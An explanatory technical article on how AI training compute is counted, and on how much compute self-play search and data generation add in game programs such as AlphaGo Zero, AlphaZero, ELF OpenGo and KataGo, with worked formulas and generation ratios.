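# Compute spent on simulation, self-play, search and data generation in specialized AI

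## What training compute counts and what it can leave out

Training compute is the total number of operations required to train an AI model, as defined in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on AI regulation. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. A FLOP count gives the total amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) gives a chip's speed. Researchers use training compute to compare AI systems across years and fields, and some governments use it to decide which developers must report their work.

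The training compute of a language model that learns from text people wrote is fairly easy to agree on, because most of the arithmetic in the main training run goes into adjusting the model. Many specialized systems also use computation to produce the data they learn from. A program that learns Go by playing against itself has to play the games first, and a model of how molecules behave may learn from physics simulations that need a supercomputer. Whether that work belongs in the total depends on how one defines training, and the choice can change the total by a factor of hundreds.

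### How a network learns, counted in operations

A neural network is mostly a long series of multiplications and additions. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by its weights (the adjustable numbers, also called parameters), adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. Training repeats three steps. In the forward pass, the network computes an output for an example. In the backward pass, the training program compares that output with the desired one and works back through the layers to compute the gradients, which are measures of how a small change in each weight would change the error. The weight update then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

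The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, explains that each layer needs two calculations in the backward pass, one for the gradient of its own weights and one for the error passed to the layer before it. Each takes roughly as much compute as the layer's forward calculation, so the two passes together take about three times the compute of the forward pass alone. Updating the weights adds very little, because training programs usually add up the gradients over a large batch of examples and change the weights once per batch.

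The 2:1 ratio of backward-pass to forward-pass compute is a rule of thumb. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI gives a range from 1:1 to 3:1. The ratio is lower for the first layer because there is no earlier layer to pass an error back to, and small batches raise the ratio because they make updates more frequent. Epoch AI also measured the ratio on running networks and found that 2:1 was very likely right, at least for the setup it tested. Using a finished network takes only the forward pass, so at 2:1, training on an example takes about three times as much compute as running the network on it once.

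### Two ways to estimate a total

The first method works from the architecture. In a dense language model, meaning one in which every weight takes part in processing every token (a word or piece of a word), each weight contributes one multiplication and one addition per token, so the forward pass costs 2 FLOP per parameter. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* does the matrix algebra. Multiplying an N × P matrix of inputs by a P × M matrix of weights takes 2NPM operations, and the backward pass needs two more products of the same size, for 6NPM in all. N is the number of tokens and PM the number of weights, which gives

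training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The second method works from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that the job achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for other calculations to finish. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) put utilisation between 20% and 60% for language models.

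For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens of text, the first formula gives 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Eight Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, together perform 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 40% utilisation, so they would finish training in 37,500 seconds, or about ten and a half hours. The two methods agree here because the training time was calculated from the first formula's result. EleutherAI, a research group, writes them as the two sides of a single equation. For 23 real models where both estimates were possible, Erben and colleagues report an average difference of a factor of 1.4. The error grows when developers disclose less. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, gives a 90% interval of a factor of three either way for estimates it labels confident, ten for likely ones and 31 for speculative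 ones.

Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition and board-game programs, apply the same small set of weights at many positions of an image or board. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to their compute, and one has to count connections instead. This calculation is easy to get wrong. A worked example in Epoch AI's guide puts one convolutional layer at about 10¹² FLOP per image, but the guide's own formula gives about 1.6 × 10⁸, since the layer has 640,000 output values and each needs 125 multiplications and 125 additions. The example enters the image's dimensions a second time where the formula uses the filter's.

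The two methods also differ in what they count, which matters more here than a factor of 1.4. The hardware method counts everything that ran on the listed machines, including search and self-play. Erben and colleagues consider this an advantage, but nobody can tell afterwards how the operations were divided among these uses. The method also misses any machine that is not on the list, such as another company's servers or a room of ordinary processors running the simulations. The formula with the 6 in it counts only the passes that lead to weight updates, so anyone who wants to include data generation has to add a term for it. Two people could therefore publish figures for the same self-play program that differ by a factor of hundreds, without either having made a mistake.

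### Number formats and core-hours

Computers store numbers at different lengths. Scientific simulation commonly uses 64-bit floating point, which keeps about 16 significant digits. Neural networks tolerate much less precision and are usually trained in 16-bit floating point. Some chips run networks in 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values. Strictly speaking, operations on integers are not FLOPs.

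Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. By the textbook rule, halving the length doubles the speed, and the actual gain can be much larger because chip makers add special circuits for the short formats. In Epoch AI's averages for graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) in papers from 2021, peak speed rises from 1.05 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 64-bit to 3.66 × 10¹⁴ in 16-bit, a factor of about 35 for two halvings.

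The common convention is to ignore number format and count every operation as one. Epoch AI applies no multiplier for the format and, for older models that used integer operations, reports those. Erben and colleagues recommend the same, because a network trained in 32-bit performs only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit with the same number of operations. But they make an exception for BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with operations on 1-bit weights that use very little energy. For BitNet they suggest lowering the 6 in the formula to 0.16, a figure they derive from energy consumption rather than from a count of operations. Their argument also only compares trained networks with each other, so it doesn't justify treating a 64-bit operation in a chemistry simulation as equivalent to a 16-bit operation in a network, and adding the two together is a convenience.

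Simulation projects rarely report FLOP. They report core-hours, where one core-hour is one core of an ordinary processor (CPU) running for one hour. The hardware formula still applies:

FLOP ≈ core-hours × 3,600 seconds × peak speed per core × utilisation

Projects often leave out the last two terms. For example, a core that runs at 3 billion cycles per second and can perform 16 64-bit operations per cycle has a peak of 4.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation, one core-hour is about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP. An older core with 8 operations per cycle at 10% utilisation gives 9 × 10¹², and a newer one with 32 at 50% gives 1.7 × 10¹⁴. These values are assumed, not measured, and are meant to span ordinary server processors. The highest estimate is about twenty times the lowest, or four to five times either way from their geometric midpoint.

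A total in core-hours can also make a project's compute look larger than it is. At 40% utilisation, one hour on the average 2021 GPU equals about 10,000 mid-range core-hours if the GPU works in 16-bit, but only about 290 if it works in 64-bit. A project that used a million core-hours may therefore have performed only as many operations as 100 GPU-hours of network training. Much of the work in game engines and programs that search text databases is comparing and moving data, with little floating-point arithmetic, so converting their core-hours gives the number of operations the processors could have performed in that time, which may be more than they did perform.

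### Four kinds of compute outside the gradient updates

Gradient-update compute is the compute used in the forward and backward passes that change a model's weights. Generation compute is the compute used to produce the examples the model learns from. Comparisons between fields are misleading when some figures include generation compute and others don't. A figure for an image classifier such as AlexNet (2012) covers only the gradient updates, since people had taken and labelled the photographs, whereas the usual figure for a self-play program also covers generating the games.

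One kind of generation compute produces model-dependent data, whose value depends on the current state of the model being trained. Self-play is the clearest case, because the games record how the program plays at that stage of its training. According to figures from Erben and colleagues, producing one move in AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, took several hundred times as many operations as training on it. They argue that compute belongs in the total if it creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. This includes active learning, in which the training program picks the next examples according to what the model still gets wrong. It also includes some very small amounts of compute. In a late stage of training, the language model Tülu 405B learned from pairs of better and worse answers, which required scores from a frozen copy of the model. The gradient updates and scoring together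 took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10²⁵ for the original training.

Reusable data, such as a library of simulated molecules or a collection of answers written by a language model, stays useful when it is stored and used to train a different model. Erben and colleagues would leave the compute used to generate it out of a model's training compute. They compare it to human-written data, whose production isn't counted either. They also give practical reasons. It is hard to tell which parts of a dataset a model wrote, and the compute per example varies because a developer may generate a hundred answers to keep one.

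Other sources count much more. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports including data curation and the "teacher" models whose outputs train a smaller model. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a book-length case for limits on advanced AI, proposes the broadest count, a "compute causal graph" of every computation that could have affected the result. The graph goes back through any AI model that supplied an input and stops only where a human made a significant change.

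Excluding the compute used to generate a dataset is appealing when a hundred groups use the same public data, because adding the full amount to each group's total would count the same operations a hundred times. The exclusion is less convincing when one developer generates a dataset for one model and never releases it. That compute is still excluded, because the test is only whether the data could be reused.

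Use-time search is compute that a finished system spends finding a good answer each time someone uses it, for instance by looking ahead through possible moves or by writing many answers and choosing the best. Its total grows with every use. Erben and colleagues exclude it from training compute but count the same search when it runs inside the training loop. *Keep the Future Human* counts it separately under "output compute", which adds the compute used to produce a particular answer to the training compute of the models involved.

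Developers also run experiments that they discard, such as failed runs, trial versions and tests of settings. Epoch AI advises against counting these, partly because developers seldom report them. Erben and colleagues agree, and regard the experiments as a contribution to the general progress of the field. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* argues for counting them, because a developer could otherwise escape oversight by moving large parts of a project into branches that aren't counted.

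### Two purposes of counting

Much of this disagreement comes from people counting compute for different reasons. One is to predict what a model can do. The evidence for this use comes mostly from language models. Erben and colleagues show 231 of them, and those with larger training runs predict text better. They also note that compute does not reliably predict performance on an individual task, which is a problem for specialized systems because they are usually built for one. For prediction, a discarded experiment can reasonably count as zero because it did not train the model's weights, though it may have taught the developers something. Self-play has to count because the model would not have its skill without the games.

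The other purpose is to measure what resources a project needs and how visible it is to outsiders. Training compute tracks money, which Erben and colleagues list as one of its advantages for regulators because it directs attention to the best-funded developers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that companies that rent out computing power estimate how much each customer has used, largely from data they already collect for billing. A failed run uses as much electricity as a successful one, so for this purpose it counts in full. A provider can't tell from the total alone whether the chips were training one large model, training several small ones or serving users. The paper's example measurement also adds up activity on AI accelerators, so a developer who generates data on ordinary processors would hardly register.

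The two purposes diverge most for reusable data. A simulated dataset may be the main reason a model works, even though someone else spent the compute to generate it years earlier.

### The generation ratio

The generation ratio is a simple measure of how much a narrow count of training compute leaves out. It is the compute spent generating data divided by the compute spent on gradient updates for the same system. If the ratio is R, multiplying the gradient-update compute by 1 + R gives a total that includes data generation. That total still excludes search at use time and discarded experiments.

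For data that the network itself generates, the ratio follows from the three-to-one rule. Suppose each training example takes k forward passes to produce and the training program goes through it r times. Generation then costs k forward passes and training costs 3r, so

R ≈ k / (3r)

A game program that evaluates 300 positions to choose each move and trains once on the result uses 100 times as much compute to generate data as to train on it. If it trains on each result ten times, the ratio falls to 10. A language model that writes its own training text and trains on each token once has a ratio of only 1/3, because generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6. The ratio rises to about 3 if only one answer in ten is kept for training, and to about 33 if only one in a hundred is kept.

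A ratio well below 1 hardly matters in practice because it falls within the ordinary error of the estimates, but a ratio of 10 or more is too large for that error to hide. How reliable a ratio is depends a good deal on where the data came from. Errors in the assumed speed largely cancel when generation and training run on the same chips in the same number format, but if the data comes from ordinary processors, the ratio includes all the uncertainty of the core-hour conversion.

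## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: compute spent on self-play

AlphaGo Zero, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, has a generation ratio of about 500. It started with random weights and the rules of Go, and learned from no human games. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes the network layer by layer, so anyone can count its operations without guessing how fast the chips ran. AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, used nearly the same method for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. DeepMind reported how many chips generated AlphaZero's games and how many trained its network, which allows a second estimate from the hardware.

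### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single network, which takes as input a board position and the seven positions before it. The network outputs a probability for each possible move and a number between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win. Neither output is useful at the start of training.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) turns these rough outputs into better moves by looking ahead. It builds a tree of positions that could follow from the current one. Each simulation adds one position to the tree:

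1. The program starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the network hasn't evaluated yet.
2. The network evaluates that position in one forward pass, and the program stores the move probabilities in the tree.
3. The program goes back up the path. For every move on it, it raises the visit count by one and updates the average of all evaluations below that move.

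On the way down, the program always takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average evaluation so far, and U is a bonus for moves it has hardly explored:

U = c × P × √(total visits to all moves here) / (1 + N)

P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to it, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. Suppose the moves in a position have 100 visits in total and c is 1. A move with P = 0.5 and 60 visits gets a bonus of 0.5 × 10 / 61, or about 0.08. A second move with P = 0.1 and 4 visits gets 0.1 × 10 / 5, or 0.2. The program will choose the second move over the first unless the first move's average evaluation is higher by about 0.12 or more.

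AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before every move. For the first 30 moves of a game, it picked each move at random in proportion to the visit counts, so that the games would differ. After that, it played the most visited move. As training data, the program saved the position at every turn, each move's share of the visits, and the eventual winner.

Training then adjusts the weights to make the network's outputs agree with the records. The quantity it reduces is

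loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the predicted winner v with the actual winner z. The middle term is small when the network's move probabilities p match the visit shares π, and the last term keeps the weights θ from growing too large. (This c is a different constant from the one in the search.) The loop works because the search usually finds better moves than the network alone would. The network learns to imitate the search, and the next search starts from a better network. Search still made a large difference at the end of training. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the final network scored 3,055 when it played its most probable move and 5,185 when it could search for five seconds.

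A simulation requires one forward pass, plus bookkeeping that takes little arithmetic. *AlphaGo Zero*, an independent analysis of the algorithm, notes that the search is inherently sequential, because each simulation's path depends on the results of earlier ones. DeepMind got around this by running several simulations at once and sending positions to the chips in groups of eight.

### Operations in the 40-day run

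DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, first for three days with a smaller network and then for 40 days with one about twice as deep. Nearly all the arithmetic in the larger network happens in 78 identical convolutional layers. Each applies 256 filters of 3 × 3 points to 256 input channels at all 361 points of the board, which takes

2 × 361 × 256 × 256 × 9 ≈ 4.3 × 10⁸ FLOP

A forward pass through 78 such layers takes 3.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. The search for one move needs 1,600 passes, or 5.3 × 10¹³ FLOP. Training on one position needs the equivalent of three passes, or 1.0 × 10¹¹ FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* gives almost the same figures, 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP for the search and 10¹¹ FLOP for training.

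Over the 40 days the program played 29 million games, and DeepMind updated the network on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions. The paper doesn't give an average game length. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), an outsider's reconstruction first posted on the blog yuzeh.com, uses 211 moves. With that value,

search ≈ 29 million × 211 × 5.4 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP

gradient updates ≈ 3.1 million × 2,048 × 10¹¹ ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

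and the generation ratio is about 520. In the formula R ≈ k / (3r), k is 1,600 and r is almost exactly 1, since the program made 6.1 billion moves and the training batches contained 6.3 billion positions. DeepMind drew those positions at random from the latest 500,000 games, so some came up several times and others never did. At an average of one draw per position, roughly a third of the moves never entered a training batch, although each had cost a full search.

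The three-day run has a lower ratio, about 385, because DeepMind trained on each position 1.4 times on average.

This count excludes the self-play games used to test new networks. After every 1,000 updates, the new network played 400 games against the best network so far and replaced it if it won more than 55% of them. The 40-day run had 3,100 such tests, or 1.24 million games, which took about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP if they were as long as the other self-play games. On that estimate, testing took over 20 times as much compute as the updates but adds only about 4% to the total. The test games produced no training data, but they determined which network generated the next games, so they are arguably part of training.

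### Game length, resignation and tree reuse

DeepMind reported the number of simulations, games and batches, so the main uncertainties are how long the games were and whether every simulation needed a new forward pass.

AlphaGo Zero resigned clearly lost games to save compute. DeepMind set the resignation threshold so that the program could have won fewer than 5% of the games it resigned, and checked this by switching resignation off in a tenth of games. Those games ended only when both sides passed or after 722 moves. If they all ran to 722 moves and the other games averaged 211, the overall average would be 262, which would raise the search total to 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP and the ratio to about 650. The true average could also be below 211. AlphaZero's hardware figures, worked out below, suggest that its self-play Go games averaged about 146 moves, which would make AlphaGo Zero's ratio 360.

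Resignation lowers the ratio here only because the number of training batches is fixed. If a developer instead trained once on every move, resignation would reduce search and training compute by the same proportion.

The effect of tree reuse on compute is harder to assess. After each move, the program kept the part of the tree below the move it had played, including the visit counts. If it then ran 1,600 new simulations, reuse improved the search without reducing compute. If the 1,600 included the visits it had kept, the search used less compute, and half as much if half the visits were kept. DeepMind reports that 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds per search, which fits the first reading better. The 40-day run also used a transposition table, so the program could reuse an evaluation when it reached the same position through a different order of moves. DeepMind doesn't report how often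 this happened.

If games lasted 146 moves and search took half the compute, the ratio would still be 180, and none of these corrections brings the two kinds of compute close to equal.

### The same network trained on human games

DeepMind also trained the smaller network on games between human amateurs, with the same architecture and also for three days. This network predicted professional players' moves more accurately than the self-taught one (54.3% against 49.0%), but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of starting training. The two runs would look similar in a narrow count of training compute, which would leave out about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP of search in the self-play run. That search is the main difference between the runs and the likely reason the self-taught player was so much better.

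To compare architectures, Silver and colleagues also trained four networks, including one with the older design of AlphaGo Lee (the version that beat Lee Sedol), on the last 2 million self-play games of an earlier run. At 211 moves per game, those games contain about 10²² FLOP of search. The four networks learned enough from them to show differences of around 600 Elo points between designs. This reuse complicates the classification of self-play as model-dependent data. According to *Training Compute Thresholds*, the positions "would lose significant value if used to train an entirely different model".

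So the late games of a strong player are reusable. Early games, played by a barely trained network, are probably useless to anyone else, but AlphaGo Zero could not have produced the late games without them. This dependence is the better reason to count the search, because it would hold even if every game were later useful to someone else.

### AlphaZero's hardware

AlphaZero simplified the method. It ran 800 simulations per move, dropped the test games, and generated every game with the latest version of the network. It also did not rotate and reflect each position to get eight training examples from one, as AlphaGo Zero had done in Go, because chess and shogi lack these symmetries. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong.

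*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, generated the self-play games, while 64 second-generation TPUs trained the network. That is about 78 chips generating games for every chip used in training.

The timings in the preprint are consistent with each search running on a single chip. The Go run lasted 34 hours, so the 5,000 chips had 6.1 × 10⁸ chip-seconds available. At 0.2 seconds per search and one chip per search, they could have played 3.1 billion moves, or 146 in each of the 21 million games. The same calculation gives 92 moves per game for chess and 112 for shogi, counting both players' moves, and these are all realistic lengths. If each search had used four chips, as in DeepMind's matches, the average Go game would have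 lasted only 36 moves.

With the smaller of AlphaGo Zero's two networks, generating 3.1 billion self-play moves at 800 simulations each takes 4.0 × 10²² operations, and training on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions takes 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Self-play therefore takes about 285 times as much compute as training, well above the ratio of 78 from counting chips.

Peak speeds give something in between. The first-generation TPU, which Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, describe, has a peak of 92 trillion operations per second. The AlphaZero preprint gives no speed for the second generation. Assuming 45 trillion per chip, the hardware ratio is

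(5,000 × 92) / (64 × 45) ≈ 160

This would equal the ratio of operations only if both groups of chips ran at the same utilisation. In self-play, each chip evaluated 4,000 Go positions per second, which is 6.5 × 10¹³ operations per second, or 70% of its peak. The training chips averaged 1.8 × 10¹³, or 40% of the assumed peak. Correcting 160 for this difference gives 280, almost the same as the direct count. The calculation also supports the choice of the smaller network, because the larger one would have needed 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, more than the chip can do.

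### Search during matches

The finished programs use the same search when they play an opponent, but this takes little compute compared with training. At the speed above, four TPUs searching for five seconds perform about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations. At five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero would have to play both sides of over a million games to match the search compute of its 40-day run.

The number of positions searched is a poor guide to compute. DeepMind (2018) reports that AlphaZero searched 60,000 chess positions per second on four TPUs and 44 processor cores, while Stockfish, a conventional chess program, searched about 60 million per second on 44 cores. At roughly 2.9 × 10⁹ operations per chess position, AlphaZero's network performed 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Forty-four cores with a peak of 4.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s each can perform at most 2.1 × 10¹². AlphaZero therefore did about 80 times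 as much arithmetic per second as Stockfish while searching a thousandth as many positions.

### Integer operations

AlphaZero's self-play ran on first-generation TPUs, which multiply 8-bit integers, so a literal count of floating-point operations misses almost all of it. The count includes only the 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP on the training chips. This matches the gradient-update figure, but only because of the chips' number formats. If DeepMind had played the same games on graphics processors in 16-bit floating point, the literal count would have been nearly 300 times higher.

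AlphaGo Zero very probably has the same problem. Its paper refers to the same TPU design, and its smaller network evaluated 4,000 positions per second in self-play, the same rate as AlphaZero in Go.

Counting operations from the network's layers avoids the difficulty, since the layers need the same number of multiplications in any format. An 8-bit operation should arguably count for less because it uses fewer resources. Counting it as half of a 16-bit operation, the textbook rule for shorter formats, would lower AlphaZero's ratio in Go from 285 to about 140, and self-play would still account for most of the compute.

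### Published estimates

Epoch AI has published inconsistent figures for AlphaGo Zero's training compute. Its table of models lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, close to the 6.3 × 10²⁰ calculated above for gradient updates alone, and AlphaGo Master, a sister program that started from human games, at 3.4 × 10²⁰. But in an overview of large models, Epoch AI names these two as the first models trained on more than 10²³ FLOP. Only a count that includes self-play would reach that total.

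A list of training clusters from Epoch AI gives 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP and 5,064 chips for AlphaZero. The chip count includes the 5,000 TPUs that played the games, but the compute figure is too low to include their work. Even over the nine-hour chess run, the shortest of the three, it works out to only 6.7 × 10¹¹ operations per second per chip, less than 1% of a first-generation TPU's peak. Using these two figures to estimate utilisation would therefore give a result that is much too low.

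*How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, published on yuzeh.com, bases its estimate on the time per move instead of the number of operations. One machine that takes 0.4 seconds per move can make 648,000 moves in three days, while 4.9 million games of 211 moves contain about a billion. The reconstruction concludes that DeepMind used 1,595 machines with four TPUs each, or 6,380 TPUs, and that repeating the 40-day run would cost $35 million at March 2018 rental prices.

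The factor of four is probably wrong, because DeepMind describes a four-TPU machine for matches, while AlphaZero's timings show one chip per search in self-play. Removing it reduces the estimate to about 1,600 TPUs for the three-day run and 1,400 for the 40-day run, and the cost to about $9 million. A participant in *Zero performance*, a computer Go mailing list discussion, also uses an estimate of more than 1,500 TPUs for self-play, compared with 64 graphics processors for training.

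### Two Go runs with the same number of updates

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the journal version of the AlphaZero paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports a different Go run from the preprint's. The run again used 5,000 TPUs for self-play and 700,000 training batches of 4,096 positions, but it used 16 training TPUs instead of 64 and took 13 days instead of 34 hours. If the self-play TPUs were busy throughout and each search still took 0.2 seconds, they performed about nine times as much search as in the preprint's run.

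| Run | Self-play search (operations) | Gradient updates (FLOP) | Generation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 2.7 × 10²² | 7.0 × 10¹⁹ | 385 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 3.3 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²⁰ | 520 |
| AlphaZero, chess, 9 hours | 9.4 × 10²¹ | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 375 |
| AlphaZero, shogi, 12 hours | 8.1 × 10²¹ | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 250 |
| AlphaZero, Go, 34 hours | 4.0 × 10²² | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 285 |
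| AlphaZero, Go, 13 days | 3.6 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 2,600 |

The AlphaGo Zero rows use 211 moves per game. The AlphaZero rows are upper estimates because they assume the self-play chips were fully busy.

The two AlphaZero runs in Go used the same amount of compute for gradient updates, but the 13-day run may have used nine times as much compute overall as the 34-hour run. The extra games brought little visible improvement in final strength. The 34-hour version won 60 of 100 games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero, and the 13-day version won 61%, although the time limits differed between the matches.

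Earlier in training, the extra games did make a difference. The preprint's run passed AlphaGo Lee after 165,000 updates and 8 hours, and the journal's run after 74,000 updates and 30 hours. With more new games for each update, the network seems to have needed fewer updates, though DeepMind may also have changed other settings, such as the learning rate. To reach the same level, the journal's run used less than half the gradient-update compute (1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP against 3.3 × 10¹⁹) but almost four times the self-play compute (3.5 × 10²² operations against 9.3 × 10²¹). Counting only gradient updates would therefore make the journal's run appear to use less compute than the preprint's, although it used more overall.

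## KataGo and later game programs: how much of the self-play cost can be removed

KataGo, an open-source Go program, surpassed a close copy of AlphaZero with about a fiftieth of the compute. The generation ratio fell by much less, from roughly 600 to roughly 50. If AlphaZero's ratio, which is in the hundreds, only reflected a wasteful early design, later programs should need far less self-play to reach the same strength, and their ratios should fall towards 1. The first prediction has held up well, but KataGo's ratio is still far above 1.

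### KataGo against ELF OpenGo

ELF OpenGo is Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) report in *ELF OpenGo* that 2,000 GPUs generated its games while 8 trained the network. Over 16 days the program played about 20 million games, with 1,600 simulations per move. An earlier prototype won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

The paper also gives a ratio of self-play to training of "roughly 13:1". This is almost certainly the number of games per training batch, not a ratio of compute, because 20 million games divided by 1.5 million batches is about 13.

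*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) reports that KataGo's main run lasted 19 days on at most 28 GPUs, of the same model that Facebook used for ELF OpenGo. That is about 1.4 GPU-years, compared with 74 for ELF OpenGo up to its final network. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo with equal numbers of simulations, and 254 of 400 when both programs had 7.5 seconds per move.

Wu's factor of 50 is the ratio of the two GPU-year totals, which include training. Counting only the network evaluations in self-play, weighted by network size, also gives a factor of about 50. The comparison with AlphaZero itself is less certain. Wu puts its Go run at 41 TPU-years, but 5,000 self-play chips would use 19 TPU-years in the 34 hours given in DeepMind's preprint and 178 in the 13 days given in the journal version.

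### Where the savings came from

KataGo's main change to the search was to vary the amount of search from one move to the next. Through self-play, the network learns both to predict the winner and to choose moves, and these tasks need different amounts of search. Each game has only one result, so learning to predict the winner works best with many games, even if the play is slightly worse. Learning to choose moves needs deep searches, because a shallow search mostly repeats the network's existing move choices.

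KataGo therefore runs a full search on a random quarter of moves, covering up to 1,000 positions for most of the run, and a shorter search of up to 200 positions on the rest. The average is 400 positions per move, a quarter of ELF OpenGo's 1,600. But only the fully searched moves become training examples, so each example requires one full search and, on average, three shorter ones, for a total of 1,600 positions, the same as in ELF OpenGo.

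To measure what each change was worth, Wu removed it and repeated about the first two days of training. The factors give how much longer the run then took to reach the same strength:

| Change removed | Extra training time |
|---|---|
| Mixed cheap and full searches | 1.37× |
| Forced exploration of unlikely moves, then removed from the training targets | 1.25× |
| Layers that summarise the whole board | 1.60× |
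| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30× |
| Predicting the score and who owns each point | 1.65× |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55× |

The largest gain came from extra training targets. If a program loses a game because it misjudged one corner, the network can't learn from the result alone where the mistake was. A prediction for every point on the board produces a large error in that corner and small ones elsewhere. These targets need no additional search. Because the network learns more from each game, it needs fewer games and fewer updates, which lowers total compute but has little effect on the ratio of games to updates.

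The six factors multiply to about 9, well short of 50. Wu suspects that 9 is too low, because the benefit of several changes was still growing when the short runs ended, and attributes some of the remaining gap to implementation. KataGo also began with a small network and moved to larger ones as it improved. Wu measures the compute for one evaluation as the number of blocks of layers times the square of the number of channels. By this measure, an evaluation by the first network takes 4% of the compute of one by the last. When the published sample counts are weighted this way, starting small saved about 40% of the self-play compute, but it also saved a similar share of the training compute.

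Unlike the other methods, re-using positions lowers the ratio directly. KataGo generated 241 million training positions and trained on 954 million, so it used each about four times. ELF OpenGo trained on about 3 billion positions from 20 million games. If those games averaged 211 moves, the length used above for AlphaGo Zero, it used each position about 0.7 times on average.

### KataGo's generation ratio

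ELF OpenGo's final network was trained for 1.29 million batches, or about 2.6 billion positions. KataGo trained on 954 million positions, but part of that training used smaller networks, so it took as much compute as about 590 million positions on the full-size network. KataGo therefore used 4.4 times less compute than ELF OpenGo on gradient updates. It used 50 times less on self-play, so its ratio of self-play compute to gradient-update compute was about 11 times lower (50 / 4.4).

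ELF OpenGo played 17 million games. At 211 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move, minus the 20% that Wu deducts for repeated positions, its ratio is about 600. Dividing by 11 gives about 50 for KataGo. If the games averaged 146 moves instead, the ratios would be about 415 for ELF OpenGo and 36 for KataGo.

The GPU counts suggest the same fall. ELF OpenGo used 250 self-play GPUs for every training GPU. KataGo used 16 self-play GPUs for the first two days and 24 afterwards, a total of 440 GPU-days, while its one permanent training GPU used 19. Its ratio of self-play to training was therefore 23, again 11 times lower than ELF OpenGo's. A second GPU trained the next larger network for part of the run. If it had run throughout, the ratio would have been 12.

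The formula R ≈ k / (3r), with 1,600 positions searched per example and each example used four times, gives a higher value, 133. This is best read as an upper limit, because Wu's comparison implies only 450 to 650 full evaluations per example, partly because KataGo searched less once a game was practically decided.

### Learning from two simulations per move

Cutting the number of simulations is the most direct way to lower the ratio, but AlphaZero's method fails if there are too few. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three possible moves, to which the network assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Only the third move wins. Picking moves at random with these probabilities wins 20% of the time. A search with two simulations that tries only the two most likely moves never finds the winning one, so the search makes play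 worse, and a network trained to imitate it would get worse too.

Their algorithm, Gumbel AlphaZero, chooses its candidates at random instead:

1. It adds a random number, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each move's probability and keeps the moves with the highest sums. This is equivalent to drawing different moves one after another in proportion to their probabilities.
2. It divides the simulations among these candidates in rounds and drops the worse half after each round. With 16 candidates and 200 simulations, there are four rounds of about 50.
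3. It plays the move with the highest total of random number, log-probability and a scaled evaluation from the search.

In the example, the winning move is among the two candidates 49% of the time. If the evaluations are right, using the same random numbers in the first and last steps guarantees that the chosen move is on average at least as good as one drawn from the network's own probabilities. The training target also has to change. *MiniZero* (2023), a comparison of these algorithms, explains that too few moves receive visits for the visit counts to serve as the target, so the algorithm builds one from the evaluations.

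Danihelka and colleagues tested the idea on a 9 × 9 Go board with MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which learns a model of the game instead of receiving the rules. Ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with 2. All versions could use 800 simulations in the strength tests, so the reduction in simulations applied only to training.

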